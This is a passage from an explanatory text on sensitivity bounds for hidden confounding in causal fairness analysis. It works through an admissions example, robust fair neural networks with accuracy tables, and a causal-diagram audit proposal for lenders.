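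This limits the total effect in the admissions example. To estimate the admission rate if everyone were a man, the analyst gives the actual men different weights, so that the hidden factor is as common among them as among all applicants. If Γ is 2, every weight must be between 0.75 and 1.5. The lowest possible rate gives each admitted man a weight of 0.75, which makes 0.59 × 0.75 = 0.4425. The highest rate if everyone were a woman gives each rejected woman a weight of 0.75, which makes 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.5875. The total effect could therefore be as low as −0.145. Repeating the calculation for other values gives:

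| Γ | Probability of being a man, given the hidden factor | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.14 |
| 1.34 | 43% to 57% | 0 to 0.25 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | −0.145 to 0.355 |
| no limit | 0% to 100% | −0.43 to 0.57 |

A hidden factor that raises the probability of guessing someone's gender correctly from 50% to 57% could produce the whole 14-point gap. That is a weak association compared with the hiring example, where region changes the probability of belonging to the majority from 50% to 70% or 30% (Γ = 2.33). However, Γ limits only how closely the hidden factor is related to the group. The calculation allows the factor to be as closely related to admission as the data permit, so a real factor with the same Γ would usually explain less of the gap.

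Schröder and colleagues derive similar bounds for the direct, indirect and spurious effects, allowing the protected attribute to share hidden causes with the outcome, the mediators and the confounders. Their model doesn't include a hidden common cause of mediator and outcome, which Kruskal suspected at Berkeley. An analysis of the Berkeley data could therefore pass their test for every value of Γ and still reach the wrong conclusion about whether the admissions committees discriminated.

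They also train neural networks to make predictions whose worst-case effects stay close to zero. On invented data with a hidden common cause of X and Y, at the second of four levels of strength, the direct effect of an ordinary network could be as large as 0.14. It could be 0.06 for a network trained to be fair on the assumption of no hidden causes, and 0.01 for one trained on the bounds. The robust network paid for this in accuracy. The following table shows how often each network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

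| Strength of the hidden cause | Ordinary | Fair if there are no hidden causes | Fair within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

At the third level the robust network is almost useless as a predictor. Random guessing would meet the same fairness standard, so anyone who uses this method has to report accuracy along with the fairness guarantee.

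The same study used a US survey of prison inmates to predict the sentences of drug offenders, with Γ set to 2. The ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-White offenders, and the robust one predicted similar sentences for both groups. The training worked as intended, but nobody knows the true effects in these data, so the result can't show that a Γ of 2 was large enough.

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes that lenders publish their causal diagram before using a model. Auditors would then measure the share of decisions that change when the protected attribute changes along forbidden paths. The estimated share was 43% in simulated data on 10,000 loan applicants, with discrimination against women built in. Kareem and Çeliktaş then added a hidden cause and increased its strength. At the highest strength,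 the lower limit of the estimate was still about 21%, well above their tolerance of 5%. On 1,000 real records from a German credit dataset, the estimate was 20% and its lower limit never fell below 17%.

Another test in the same article shows that such robustness does not extend to a missing arrow in the diagram. When Kareem and Çeliktaş removed the arrow from gender to the decision, the measured share fell from 43% to 1%, although the data still contained the same discrimination. A lender that publishes a diagram without that arrow would pass the audit. The strengths they tried, from 0 to 1.5, are also hard to interpret because they are not tied to factors that might exist in a real credit market.

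### When an interval is too wide to use

An interval is too wide to support a decision if different values inside it would lead to different decisions. An interval of 0.13 to 0.50 for a direct effect is wide, but all of it is above a tolerance of 0.1, so a regulator could find a violation without knowing how large it is. An interval of −0.02 to 0.12 is much narrower, but it includes values above and below the tolerance, so the regulator couldn't tell whether there is a violation.

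Without assumptions, the bounds on the total effect always include zero, so they can never support a finding of discrimination on their own, and they can't rule out discrimination either. Treating an interval of −0.45 to 0.55 as "no evidence of discrimination" would reward an institution for keeping poor records, since recording the hidden factor is often the only way to narrow the interval.

The important number in a sensitivity analysis is how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to change the conclusion, and the best way to judge that strength is to compare it with recorded factors. If the conclusion would still hold with a hidden cause several times as strong as any recorded one, a critic should have to name a plausible candidate for a stronger cause. The 14-point admissions gap would fail this test if any recorded factor changed the probability of being a man by more than 7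 points and also strongly influenced admission.

How much uncertainty is acceptable also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A university could reasonably remove names from application forms even if it knows only that the direct effect is between −0.02 and 0.30, since the change is cheap and does little harm if the effect is zero. That interval would be too wide for a court deciding how much a rejected applicant lost.
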